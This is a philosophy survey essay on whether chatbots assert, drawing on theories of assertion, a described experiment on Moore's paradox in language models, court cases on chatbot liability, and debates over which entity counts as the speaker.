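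Mandelkern and Dorst argue in *Assertion is Weak* (2022) that the rule is much easier to obey than Williamson thinks. Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 of her colleagues hold one each. When someone asks who will win, Jill answers, "It'll be Claire. She bought 500 tickets!" This seems a perfectly good answer, although Jill should give it only a one-in-four chance of being true. Mandelkern and Dorst conclude that people should say what they believe, and that believing something takes much less confidence than philosophers have supposed.

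Most philosophers would say that Jill is predicting, not asserting. A quiz contestant's guess is also a standard example of saying something without asserting it. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that nobody has found a way to separate guesses and predictions from assertions without stipulating a stricter rule for assertions. They also point out that Moore's absurdity arises for all three. Jill can't comfortably say "It'll be Claire, but I don't know that it will," even though everyone realises that she doesn't know.

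If they are right, we can't safely concede that chatbots guess while denying that they assert. But a weaker rule is only easier to follow, and that doesn't make it apply to chatbots. And if the rule is to say what one believes, only something with beliefs can follow it.

Robert Stalnaker describes assertion by its effect on a conversation. The participants take certain things for granted, which he calls the common ground, and to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground. If someone tells the traveller that Madrid is the capital and he doesn't object, they can both take that for granted when they go on to discuss embassies. The speaker has to keep track of what the participants take for granted and intend to change it. Grice's account is similar, but it also requires her to intend that her audience accept the proposition *because* they recognise her intention.

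Williams and Bayne report that studies up to 2024 found models' ability to reason about other people's states of mind to be brittle. However, a chatbot receives the whole conversation each time it produces a token, so its later outputs can build on the answer about Madrid without any separate memory of what the user has accepted. That may be enough to keep a conversation in order, but adding to a shared record isn't yet making a proposal, since a thermometer that prints its readings on a roll of paper also adds to a record that people rely on.

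### Outputs that are supposed to be true

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, treat assertion as a social practice governed by norms, and argue that current models can't take part in it. In their view, an asserter must produce outputs with a descriptive function (roughly, outputs that are supposed to be true or informative), and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. Its outputs are supposed to be likely continuations of a text. If the text is a confused tourist's diary, "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" may be the right continuation, and the model hasn't malfunctioned by producing it. Butlin and Viebahn think this may change when engineers tune a model for correctness, or for "groundedness", which is agreement with its sources. A tuned model that answered "Barcelona" when asked for Spain's capital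 would fail by the standard it was tuned to meet.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) draw the same line for beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. They argue that no state of a merely pre-trained model has truth as its standard, even if the model has formed an internal picture of the world. The picture serves to predict text, and a simpler but false one would be no worse if it predicted the text better. But when engineers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and those ratings are based partly on truthfulness, its internal states can acquire truth as a standard and so become beliefs.

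This depends on what the ratings reward. A rater who can't tell a true answer from a plausible false one will give both high marks, so one could say that the answers are supposed to *seem* true. The argument is stronger when an automatic scorer compares a model's answers with known solutions, since a plausible wrong answer gets no credit. A chatbot may have had both kinds of training, so perhaps its arithmetic is supposed to be true and its restaurant recommendations are supposed to please users.

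It doesn't take much to have a descriptive function. A thermometer's reading is supposed to be correct, and so is the line about the 16:10 train from the forgotten printer at the station. Butlin and Viebahn need their second requirement to exclude the thermometer and the printer.

### What would count as a sanction?

According to Williams and Bayne, who set out the argument in detail, Butlin and Viebahn place three conditions on being open to sanction:

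- *Tracking*: those who deal with the speaker keep track of how credible it is.
- *Sensitivity*: the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- *Cost*: losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that chatbots meet the first condition, since users can notice how reliable a chatbot is. They think some chatbots may meet the second as well, because people's judgements of credibility shape a model's dispositions when engineers train it on human ratings. Chatbots fail the third. Butlin and Viebahn don't offer a theory of interests, but they suggest that to have interests a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think current models meet either requirement.

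To show that the third condition is necessary, they describe a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds, but it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button sanctions it.

Like the example of the stones on the hillside, the thermometer example shows less than this, because a thermometer lacks much more than an interest in its credibility. Williams and Bayne point out that it can't defend or explain its readings, and doesn't switch between reporting, asking and pretending. They think that if we added such abilities one by one, we would become less confident in denying that it was at least on the way to asserting.

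When users give a chatbot's answers a thumbs-down, the company collects the ratings and engineers adjust the model's parameters so that it produces fewer answers of the kind people disliked. This retraining sanctions the model only if the adjustment is bad for it, which depends on whether the model has any stake in how its parameters are set. Otherwise, retraining is like recalibrating the thermometer. It doesn't matter much that users act through the company, since people also sanction a dishonest tradesman by complaining to a regulator. But if the company responds to complaints by replacing the model with a successor, the model that gave the false answers never undergoes the supposed punishment.

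Correction within a conversation works faster. If the user writes "No, it's Madrid," the chatbot's later outputs fit the correction. A teacher corrected this way would be slightly embarrassed, and if it happened often, her pupils would stop believing her. But as far as anyone knows, the chatbot only processes the correction as more text.

But children also learn from plain correction. Williams and Bayne imagine a carer telling a toddler, "That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros." They also say that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense. This seems mistaken, because a child is much worse off if nobody believes her when she says her ear hurts. So Butlin and Viebahn can accept that toddlers meet the third condition. They would have more trouble with the second, since toddlers aren't sensitive to their reputation the way adults are.

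People most often sanction one another by withdrawing trust. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that anyone who publicly asserts a proposition should stake some reputation on it. Chatbots have reputations, and when users abandon an unreliable one, the company loses money, but it is hard to see what the model loses. An anonymous commenter who will never post again also has little to lose. He could still suffer if his readers found out who he was, however, and Butlin and Viebahn require only that an asserter *can* be sanctioned, not that anyone will do it.

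A software agent that tells a second agent where a file is makes a harder case for Butlin and Viebahn. If its earlier messages have been wrong, the second agent may disregard this one, and the loss of credibility will then frustrate the first agent's goal of completing its task. If it then begins checking folder names before it sends messages, because its notes record that the second agent has stopped relying on its messages, it also meets the condition of sensitivity. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that having a goal in this sense isn't caring about anything. But then caring must involve more than goals that guide behaviour, perhaps feelings, and we would need an argument that assertion requires this. Their paper is much more convincing about chatbots that only answer questions.

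### Caring, coherence and respect

Piwek denies that chatbots are speakers for a reason similar to Butlin and Viebahn's. He treats speaking as a person's contribution to a normative social activity, in which a speaker must care about how others assess her contributions and engage with how they assess one another's. He contrasts speaking with the automatic generation of strings that readers take to be English or Chinese, and uses the phrase "chatbot conceit" for designs that frame this generation as speaking by presenting it as dialogue. He leaves it as a challenge to work out what must be added to automatic generation to get speaking.

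Only one of his two conditions is clearly testable. Researchers can find out whether a chatbot takes part in assessing claims, for instance by giving it two users who disagree about the capital of Spain and checking whether it supports the one with better evidence or the one who wrote last. It is much less clear what would show that it *cares* how the users judge its own contribution. Consistent sensitivity to criticism would be some evidence, but the thermometer with the button is also sensitive to criticism.

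The title of Reto Gubelmann's 2024 paper describes it as a "Kantian-cum-pragmatist case" that speech acts are beyond language models "for now". Williams and Bayne cite him for the claims that models lack intentions and intrinsic interests. The claim about interests fits the Kantian idea that an agent sets her own ends, while a tool serves other people's. On this view, a chatbot's aim of informing the user wouldn't be enough for a speech act if the aim were only its designers'.

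But people didn't choose all their ends either. Evolution and upbringing gave them most of what they care about, including their concern for their reputation. If those ends are their own, it must be because of the role the ends play in their lives now, and a machine's ends could in principle come to play such a role, whatever their origin. The words "for now" in Gubelmann's title suggest he wouldn't rule this out.

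Some norms may apply to a model even if it belongs to no social practice. Hofweber and colleagues discuss norms of coherence, such as the requirement not to believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. They call a person with contradictory beliefs irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her, and a toaster arational because the norm doesn't apply to it. They argue that coherence norms apply to some language models, but probably not to those that have only been pre-trained on ordinary text.

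When ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about the apples, it may have violated a norm that it was subject to, and such a violation is not evidence that it stands outside the practice of giving reasons. But coherence concerns only how one's beliefs fit together. A castaway who never speaks to anybody again still ought not to believe that his island is both inhabited and uninhabited. So a model could be subject to norms of coherence without owing anybody an answer, a reason or a retraction. Hofweber and colleagues' conclusion therefore supports the view that models have beliefs, which is one precondition of assertion, but it doesn't show that they meet Butlin and Viebahn's social requirement.

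Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that philosophers who concentrate on beliefs and intentions have missed what matters. Someone might concede that a computer's airport announcement isn't strictly an assertion, because the computer has no beliefs, but add that passengers learn from it in just the same way as they would from an employee. If so, Almotahari thinks, those who deny that the computer asserts have won only a quarrel about a word. He wants to show that people pass on knowledge by asserting in a way that models can't match at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

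1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the person she is talking to.
2. Present-day models can't have discursive respect, so they can't be cooperative speakers.
3. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best assertions do.
4. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
5. So present-day models can't assert.

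Almotahari takes his notion of respect from the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall. To respect something in this sense is to be disposed to give it proper weight in one's deliberation and to act accordingly, not to admire it. A boxer respects his opponent's left hook in this way. A speaker has discursive respect for her partner if she is disposed to take his goal in the conversation properly into account when deciding what to contribute, and to act on that. If he wants to know the capital of Spain, she will normally try to give him a true and relevant answer.

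Liars and hostile witnesses show no such respect, but they are not counterexamples, because the argument requires only that an asserter be able to cooperate. The argument's weak point is its second step, because chatbots seem disposed to take a user's goal into account. Kwon's experiments suggest that some even represent what the sender of a message wants. If deliberation is just the processing that leads to an answer, some chatbots appear to satisfy the definition.

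Almotahari replies that respect within a joint enterprise demands respect in return. If you take my goals into account and I benefit, I owe you the same, and if I don't give it, I am "mooching" off you. So if language models had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them respect. He holds that users owe them none, and concludes that models aren't cooperative partners. A functional substitute for respect wouldn't make them cooperative partners either, because it wouldn't give them any claim to be treated well.

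Hardly anyone feels guilty about ignoring a chatbot's goals, but someone convinced that a chatbot weighs her goals could conclude that she owes it something. Most people would sooner conclude that a disposition to help creates an obligation only if the helper can be wronged. That would preserve Almotahari's verdict on respect, but it would make whether models assert depend on whether they have moral standing, which is no easier to settle. It also becomes less obvious that such an obligation affects how a reader gains knowledge from a chatbot, since a reliable answer to her question can teach her the capital of Spain whether or not she owes the chatbot anything.

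### Toddlers and chatbots

A given chatbot may meet some of these philosophers' conditions for assertion and fail others. Williams and Bayne think it's a mistake to look for a single yes or no. Their case for chatbot assertion rests on chatbots' informative function, their switching between modes, and their readiness to defend and retract what they say. They set four objections against it: that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't reason about their audience's states of mind, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

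Cappelen and Dever would dismiss the objections by saying that existing theories of assertion are modelled too closely on human beings. Williams and Bayne reply that this response requires a more general theory, which nobody has yet produced, let alone shown to be better. They are equally dissatisfied with the proposal that a chatbot only passes on somebody else's assertion, and with Mallory's suggestion in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) that users engage in make-believe when they treat a chatbot's outputs as meaningful.

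Williams and Bayne look at how children learn to assert. When a toddler is asked what she did today and answers "Zoo!", she seems to be asserting that she went to the zoo, as her older brother would be if he gave the same answer. But she may only partly understand the word, and she has a limited ability to think about what her listener believes. Children do acquire a rudimentary grasp of the norms of assertion early, according to experiments by Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello in 2009. Williams and Bayne find it implausible that she goes from having no ability to assert to having the full ability on a particular day. They consider her a "proto-asserter", just as a child who manages a few unsteady steps is a proto-walker.

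Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots, like toddlers, are proto-asserters, because most objections show only that a chatbot partly has the relevant feature. A text-only model can't fully grasp "red", but blind people partly grasp it, and words such as "infinity" or "permissible" seem to depend less on the senses. Models have states that play some of the roles of beliefs. Chatbots also meet two of Butlin and Viebahn's conditions concerning sanctions, and Williams and Bayne take this mixed result as further evidence that chatbots have an in-between status. They don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in general. Chatbots probably understand many words better than toddlers do, though Williams and Bayne think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion overall.

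Mitchell Green and Jan Michel objected in 2022 that asserting, like promising and betting, doesn't come in degrees. The objection has some merit, because skills come in degrees more readily than entitlements and obligations do. A woman who has passed her theory test but not her practical one is partly able to drive, but she isn't partly entitled to drive alone. The comparison with walking is apt if assertion is mostly a skill. But if it is mostly a matter of what one owes to others, meeting only some of the conditions might count for nothing, as with a contract that only one party has signed.

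But people can set up intermediate statuses, such as the learner driver's provisional licence. Adults give small children a similar status. A father will believe his two-year-old when she says "Zoo!" and correct her when she says "dinosaur", but he won't accuse her of lying or demand her evidence. Proto-assertion makes sense for children because their families have this practice and everybody expects them to grow into full assertion. There is no settled practice for chatbots. Some users check every answer, and others treat a false one as a betrayal. So Williams and Bayne describe fairly what chatbots can do, but they don't explain what a user may demand of them, as an account of assertion should on the commitment view.

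### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

Researchers can use Moore's absurd sentence to test whether models register the link between assertion and belief. In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues ran this test on twelve models: eleven with public parameters, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. They tested each model with and without "reasoning", the working a model writes out before it answers.

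They began with 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed." They turned each into a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a coherent sentence ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". They told the models that a character named Robin had sincerely made each statement, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

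The models might have learned only that strings of this shape are bad, so Zheng and colleagues reworded the sentences. For every family, the models accepted the new versions no more often than the old. The researchers then kept the words but changed what the speaker was doing with them. In one scene, a teacher asks Robin to read out the line on her worksheet and add a comment of her own, and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Her reply makes sense because she isn't asserting the first half. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. For the coherent sentences, the same classroom scene raised acceptance by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When the first half wasn't the line on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that"), acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.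 So most of the models responded to whether Robin was asserting or reading aloud.

The second half of the study asked how they got these answers right. According to a standard theory of interpretation, a listener works out a speaker's situation by considering when she would have used those words:

L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S(*u* | *s*)

Here L(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a listener who hears the utterance *u* assigns to the speaker being in situation *s*, P(*s*) is the probability of that situation before the utterance, and S(*u* | *s*) is the probability that a speaker in that situation would say *u*. A model that interprets Robin this way should think she might be in a situation only if it also thinks she might say the sentence there. Zheng and colleagues described twelve situations and had each model rate, from 0 to 10, how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation.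 Separately, they had it rate how likely each situation was, given what she had said.

In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what Robin would say, nearly all the models allowed that she would assert that the skywalk is *not* safe. This fits a rule to assert what one believes, and conflicts with a rule to assert what one's evidence supports. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Haiku, also ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked many of the same models where such a sentence might have come from, the models accepted Robin's situation.

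Of the situations in which a model predicted that Robin would not utter the Moorean sentence, it still accepted 2% to 34% as possible sources of the sentence, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range rose to 27% to 58%. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

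The conclusion is plausible, but they acknowledge that the written reasoning is weak support for it, because it may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. It is also hard to know how much of the mismatch is peculiar to models without the same comparison for people. Someone who has studied philosophy might also think of Moore and give slightly inconsistent ratings.

More importantly, all the questions were about Robin, and a model could judge her assertions perfectly without making any of its own. To test whether a model's *own* answers are related to belief in the way Moore noticed, researchers could shift its internal state along a direction like the one Marks and Tegmark found, so that it treats "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as false. If the model then stopped giving that answer to a direct question but would still write the sentence as a character's line in a story, its answers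 would depend on something like belief in a way that its fiction doesn't. That wouldn't show that the model was obliged to tell the truth, but it would be better evidence for assertion than any judgement about Robin.

Chatbots can also produce a new kind of Moorean sentence, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain, but as an AI I don't have beliefs." A sentence like that would be bewildering from the teacher, but it sounds like a routine disclaimer from a chatbot, and the user will probably go on relying on the first half. She may take the second half to be false modesty, but if she accepts it, she can't be relying on the first half as an expression of the chatbot's beliefs. She may be using it as she uses a clock, or she may think that somebody other than the chatbot is vouching for it.

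## If the model does not assert, does somebody else?

A bank's computer prints "Your account is overdrawn by £40" and a machine posts the letter. Nobody at the bank wrote or read the letter, but the bank has told the customer that she is overdrawn. If the amount is wrong, she'll complain to the bank, and she won't accept the excuse that only the printer said it.

Stone and Stojnić's examples of older automatic text that plainly means something include form letters, station displays, and programs that turn weather simulations into written forecasts. Philosophers say that texts like these have derived intentionality. A form letter is about a customer's account only because people gave it that use, whereas people's thoughts, on this view, are about things without anyone having to interpret them.

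The people behind such a text may know very little about its readers. The designers of the letter never met the customer, but "your account" still refers to hers. Stone and Stojnić point out that this doesn't depend on computers, since a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you" also addresses strangers. Whoever put it up had one general intention, for "you" to mean anyone who reads it, and this covers every passing motorist.

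Searle explains derived intentionality by treating tools as extensions of human purposes. In 1981, the American philosopher John Haugeland described how to interpret a machine that manipulates symbols by formal rules. The interpreter looks for a reading on which the machine's outputs consistently make reasonable sense, given its inputs and its other outputs. The two approaches agree about the bank's computer but may disagree about a chatbot. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" makes sense as an answer to the user's question, but it is hard to find anyone at Anthropic whose purpose was to inform this user about Spain.

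Haugeland's test also can't identify a speaker. Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. That seems right about the moves, but in a tournament we would still need to know who entered the program to say who lost.

### Speaking through a machine

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) divided the speaker's role between a machine and the people who use it. He thought some programs compose their own messages. A thermometer doesn't, because its designer can predict what it will show from the temperature alone. But an online map can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, with more than a hundred steps, that perhaps no person had considered before. Nickel concluded that the program is the source of the directions' content. He also thought it absurd to hold a computer accountable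 for an assertion or a promise. So the *force* of the words, which is what makes them count as a statement or a promise, has to come from a person or a company, or else nobody is responsible for it.

Nickel compares the machine to a child on an errand. Bart gives his eight-year-old daughter Lisa money for whole wheat flour and lets her choose the brand. She needs to be able to deal with the shopkeeper, but not to run a household. If anybody asks why they bought whole wheat flour, Bart has to answer. Nickel calls a machine in Lisa's position a proxy speaker.

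The Lisa example makes this look easier than it is, because Lisa means what she says to the shopkeeper. The example shows that a proxy can have limited abilities, but not that something without intentions can be a proxy. Another of Nickel's examples supports his view better. A coffee retailer pays engineers to make a car navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. We would naturally say that the people behind the system are lying to the drivers, although none of them knows which driver will hear which false direction.

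In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) explain how someone can be committed to a statement he has never considered. Suppose a woman asserted in October 2020 that if Joe Biden won the election, he would tackle the pandemic. Once Biden had won, she was committed to the claim that he would tackle it. Similarly, a state that taxes everybody's income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a man who earned $50,000, even if no official has heard of him. When a tax collector writes to him, the collector actually makes that demand on the state's behalf. Green and Michel hold that the collector doesn't need the intentions Grice described, as long as the state has authorised him and he stays within its commitments.

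They then replace the official with machines. "Traffic I" is connected to speed cameras and automatically sends drivers letters demanding €50. "RobotCop" patrols the hard shoulder, asks a speeding driver about his circumstances, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to €20. Green and Michel's main premise is that a machine performs a speech act when it signals something in words as a proxy and stays within its principal's commitments. (The principal is the person or body for whom a proxy speaks.)

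Traffic I seems to be a counterexample to this premise. It is a proxy and its letters stay within the municipality's commitments, but Green and Michel doubt that it asserts anything, because it lacks the inner representations needed to have an objective. They could restrict the premise to machines like RobotCop, and would then have shown only that such a machine is possible, which is all they claim. But whichever machine caught the driver, the municipality has told him that he owes the money, so it can assert something through a machine that performs no speech act of its own.

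### Does Anthropic tell users about Madrid?

Stone and Stojnić accept that designers' intentions can explain the bank's letter, but deny that they can explain a chatbot's answer, since no designer chose its content or wording. This is a strong objection to the idea that designers give a chatbot's words their meaning, but a weaker one to proxy assertion. No engineer chose the 110th step on the road to Irkutsk either. The map company can still vouch for directions that none of its employees has seen, because it adopted the rule that they should describe the fastest route in its database and offered the program to the public on that basis.

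Anthropic has no comparable commitment about the capital of Spain. It could create one by announcing that it asserts whatever Claude outputs, but that would be reckless, because if two users asked about the date of an obscure battle and got different answers, the company would have asserted both. It would also be asserting the contents of stories and of letters drafted for other people. Anthropic might more sensibly promise that Claude's answers are usually reliable, but that would be a claim about Claude and wouldn't make Anthropic the asserter of each answer, just as a librarian who recommends an encyclopedia doesn't assert every entry in it.

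Williams and Bayne make the related complaint that Green and Michel's account works at best where an organisation uses a chatbot to speak for it and endorses all of its outputs. But people came to wonder whether machines assert mostly because of general-purpose chatbots. The objection limits the account's scope without refuting it, since there may be answers that nobody asserts.

The bank could also put a chatbot on its website under the heading "Ask us about your account". If the chatbot outputs that the overdraft fee is £5, the bank has told the customer so, at least if asserting means undertaking a commitment, because it invited her to rely on such answers. If she asks the same chatbot for the capital of Spain and gets "Barcelona", she has little reason to complain that the bank misinformed her, because it didn't invite her to rely on the chatbot for geography. A follower of Grice will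 also look for an intention. Nobody at the bank intended this customer to believe that the fee is £5, but the managers may have intended every customer to believe whatever answer the chatbot gave about fees.

A human spokesperson also gives answers that her employer didn't choose. Butlin and Viebahn, as Williams and Bayne report them, distinguish someone who reads out a minister's script, and so only conveys the minister's assertion, from a spokesperson who has to work out what to say. The spokesperson makes assertions of her own, about what the minister believes, and people can hold it against her if she gets this wrong.

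Williams and Bayne use the distinction between the script-reader and the spokesperson to pose a dilemma for the proxy account. If a chatbot is like the script-reader, the account ignores what separates chatbots from talking clocks, and they note that Arora's 2024 version does count talking clocks as making proxy assertions. If a chatbot is like the spokesperson, it needs understanding and mental attitudes, and whether chatbots have these was the original reason for doubting that they assert. The dilemma is a good reason not to use the proxy account to show that chatbots assert, but it weakens the claim that the bank asserts less. The minister has to answer for both the script and the spokesperson's improvised replies, even though only the spokesperson made assertions of her own.

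### Sending a chatbot's words under one's own name

A travel agent asks Claude for an email telling a client where his embassy is. She reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it under her own name. She has asserted its contents, and she meets Grice's conditions as fully as if she had typed it herself.

Where the words came from matters as little here as it did for the woman who pointed to the fallen stones. Mallory quotes a similar case from Herman Cappelen, in which someone asks people for a quarter using a scrap of text that may have been an ink spill.

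The case is less clear if the travel agent sends the draft unread. She intends her client to believe whatever the email says, but she has no particular claim about embassies in mind. If he goes to Barcelona because of the email, he can complain that she told him to go there, and "I didn't read it" excuses her no more than it would excuse someone who signed a contract unread. On a commitment view, she has asserted that the embassy is in Barcelona. A strict Gricean might deny that she said so, since she didn't mean that in particular, but would then have to explain why the client's complaint sounds natural.

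### In court

In 2013 Nickel imagined an airline whose ticket-selling program had missed some recent price rises. The airline might claim that it wasn't bound by the program's agreements with customers, because they didn't reflect the company's intentions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal decided a similar case. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its output, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. That was wrong. The chatbot's output linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out refunds once the passenger had travelled.

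Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It held instead that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. (The exchange took place in November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of program.)

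*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in the American state of Georgia, had the opposite outcome. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it output that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. The journalist soon found that this was false and didn't publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact, because ChatGPT came with warnings that it could be wrong and the journalist had his own doubts. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

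Neither decision settles who asserted anything. A company can be liable without an assertion, as when a customer slips on a shop's wet floor. Moffatt's claim was closer to the philosophical issue, because negligent misrepresentation requires that the customer was given a misleading representation. But a tribunal may attribute a statement to a company simply because the company is the right party to pay. In the Walters case, the grounds about fault and damages have no bearing on assertion, since a person can assert something false about a neighbour without being careless or costing him money. The ground about the reasonable reader is relevant, but it depends heavily on who was reading, since a more trusting reader might have taken the same words as fact.

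Nickel suggested that legal norms will partly settle on whose behalf a computer speaks, because rulings affect how seriously people take artificial speech. This is plausible. Once airlines and their customers know that airlines will have to pay for false answers, an airline that keeps its chatbot running is inviting customers to rely on it. A ruling can therefore help create a commitment that was doubtful beforehand.

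Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a gap remains even when a chatbot's owners are responsible for what it says. An assertion creates commitments between particular parties, so if a friend tells you that a fare is refundable, *she* owes *you* a reason or a retraction. Damages paid by an airline more than a year later don't replace that reason or retraction. But a company can close some of the gap by having an employee explain or correct the chatbot's answer, as Bart can explain the flour.

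The gap is much wider when someone downloads a model with published parameters and runs it on her own laptop. The developer doesn't know what she asks and hasn't invited anyone to rely on the answers. If the model outputs that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, she has nobody to demand a reason from, and the natural conclusion is that nobody asserted it.

### Which thing would the speaker be?

Even someone who thinks that chatbots do assert has to say which thing does the asserting. A user sees one name and one column of text in which the word "I" keeps appearing. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists what may lie behind it, including a model's parameters, retrieved memories, a system prompt, safety filters and several separate calls to models. The "I" may refer to the model, the service, the character, the session or a conversational role. "I was released in May" could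 be true only of something like a model or a service. "I gave you the wrong date earlier" concerns one conversation, and "I lost my passport in Barcelona" belongs to a character in a story. The paper uses the phrase "deictic laundering" for an illicit step from a role in which the word "I" occurs to a being that supposedly bears it. ("Deictic" words are those, like "I" and "here", whose reference shifts with the context.)

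According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives the most detailed list of candidates for having a mind. One is the model itself. Another is a physical instance, which is the model running on particular hardware. A virtual instance is the model running in a single conversation, whatever the hardware, and a thread is a sequence of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. Chalmers also considers the persona, or character, but doesn't favour it. Who has asserted what also depends on which candidate we choose.

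| Candidate | Two users get contradictory answers | A second model takes over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One speaker contradicts itself | A new speaker continues |
| Physical instance | Depends on which machines ran the conversations | A new speaker continues |
| Virtual instance | Two speakers disagree | A new speaker continues |
| Thread | Two speakers disagree | The same speaker continues |
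| Persona | One speaker or two, depending on whether the character is the same | The same speaker continues, if the character does |

The model is a poor candidate, because it would be asserting vast numbers of incompatible things at once. Chalmers rejects it, and *Where is the Mind?* reports that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also think attributing beliefs and desires to a model doesn't adequately predict what it does. If an asserter must be able to have beliefs, this also counts against treating the model as the asserter.

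The choice between virtual instances and threads matters when a company's software switches between a standard model and a reasoning model mid-conversation. Suppose the first model outputs that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, the user objects, and the second outputs "Sorry, I was wrong." On the thread view, a speaker has corrected itself. On the virtual instance view, which *Where is the Mind?* defends even here, the second speaker has apologised for the first, as a new press officer might apologise for her predecessor. The thread view fits the user's complaint better, because she objects to something earlier in the same conversation. But that is weak evidence of a single mind, since companies also answer for promises made on their behalf by people who have since left.

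The computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes chatbots in terms of role play. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he suggests viewing a language model as a simulator that generates many characters, or "simulacra", in superposition. Roughly, this means that the text so far fits several characters, and the model's probabilities leave open which one will emerge. The muddled tourist who calls Barcelona the capital of Spain is one such character, and nobody asserts his lines. If the helpful assistant is another, it may seem that nobody asserts that Madrid is the capital either.

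That doesn't follow, because people can inform others while playing a part. Some museums employ costumed actors to play servants of an old house, and visitors learn from them what the servants ate. The actors stay in role, but the museum vouches for the facts. So the assistant's being a character doesn't rule out an assertion, but it does mean we should look outside the role for someone who vouches for the words, as the bank does for its overdraft fee.

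Asking the chatbot who is speaking won't settle the matter. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan raised with Claude the possibility of a similar conversation in another window, and the model generated text describing the two as "two parallel instantiations of the same underlying patterns". He finds merit in such imagery but doesn't treat it as an expression of an inner life.

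Shanahan thinks that talk of a system's beliefs becomes more legitimate as the system gains ways of consulting the world. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he gives the example of a simple chatbot, which can't check whether a pot is full of water but could if engineers added a camera. The whole system, including the camera, would then be right or wrong about the pot, which gives us a reason to look beyond the language model for the speaker.

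*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about chatbots' characters. It argues that a character and its mind emerge from the interplay between user and model, as each predicts the other's behaviour and makes its own predictable. The opposing view, "illusionism", holds roughly that the character has no more of a mind than Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man called Chuck talks to in the film *Cast Away*. The model does differ from the volleyball, which predicts nothing. But the paper's minimal claim is only that it may be useful to treat characters *as if* they had beliefs and desires, and someone who thinks the speaker is a fiction could agree with that.

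### Playing along

Mallory does think the speaker is a fiction. He builds on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe. When children decide that the floor is lava, the carpet becomes a prop, and its real shape determines where they have to imagine lava. Something can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that spelled out the beginning of a story about three bears, and thought we could enjoy it much as we enjoy any other story. Mallory thinks a chatbot's output is such a prop. It is literally meaningless, but users are supposed to imagine that a character has produced it and means something by it.

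Mallory's main example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that parodied a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it, she soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum attributed such reactions to delusion. Mallory replies that if she had really believed the program was a person, she should also have believed that she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and that she wanted privacy while she typed about personal things.

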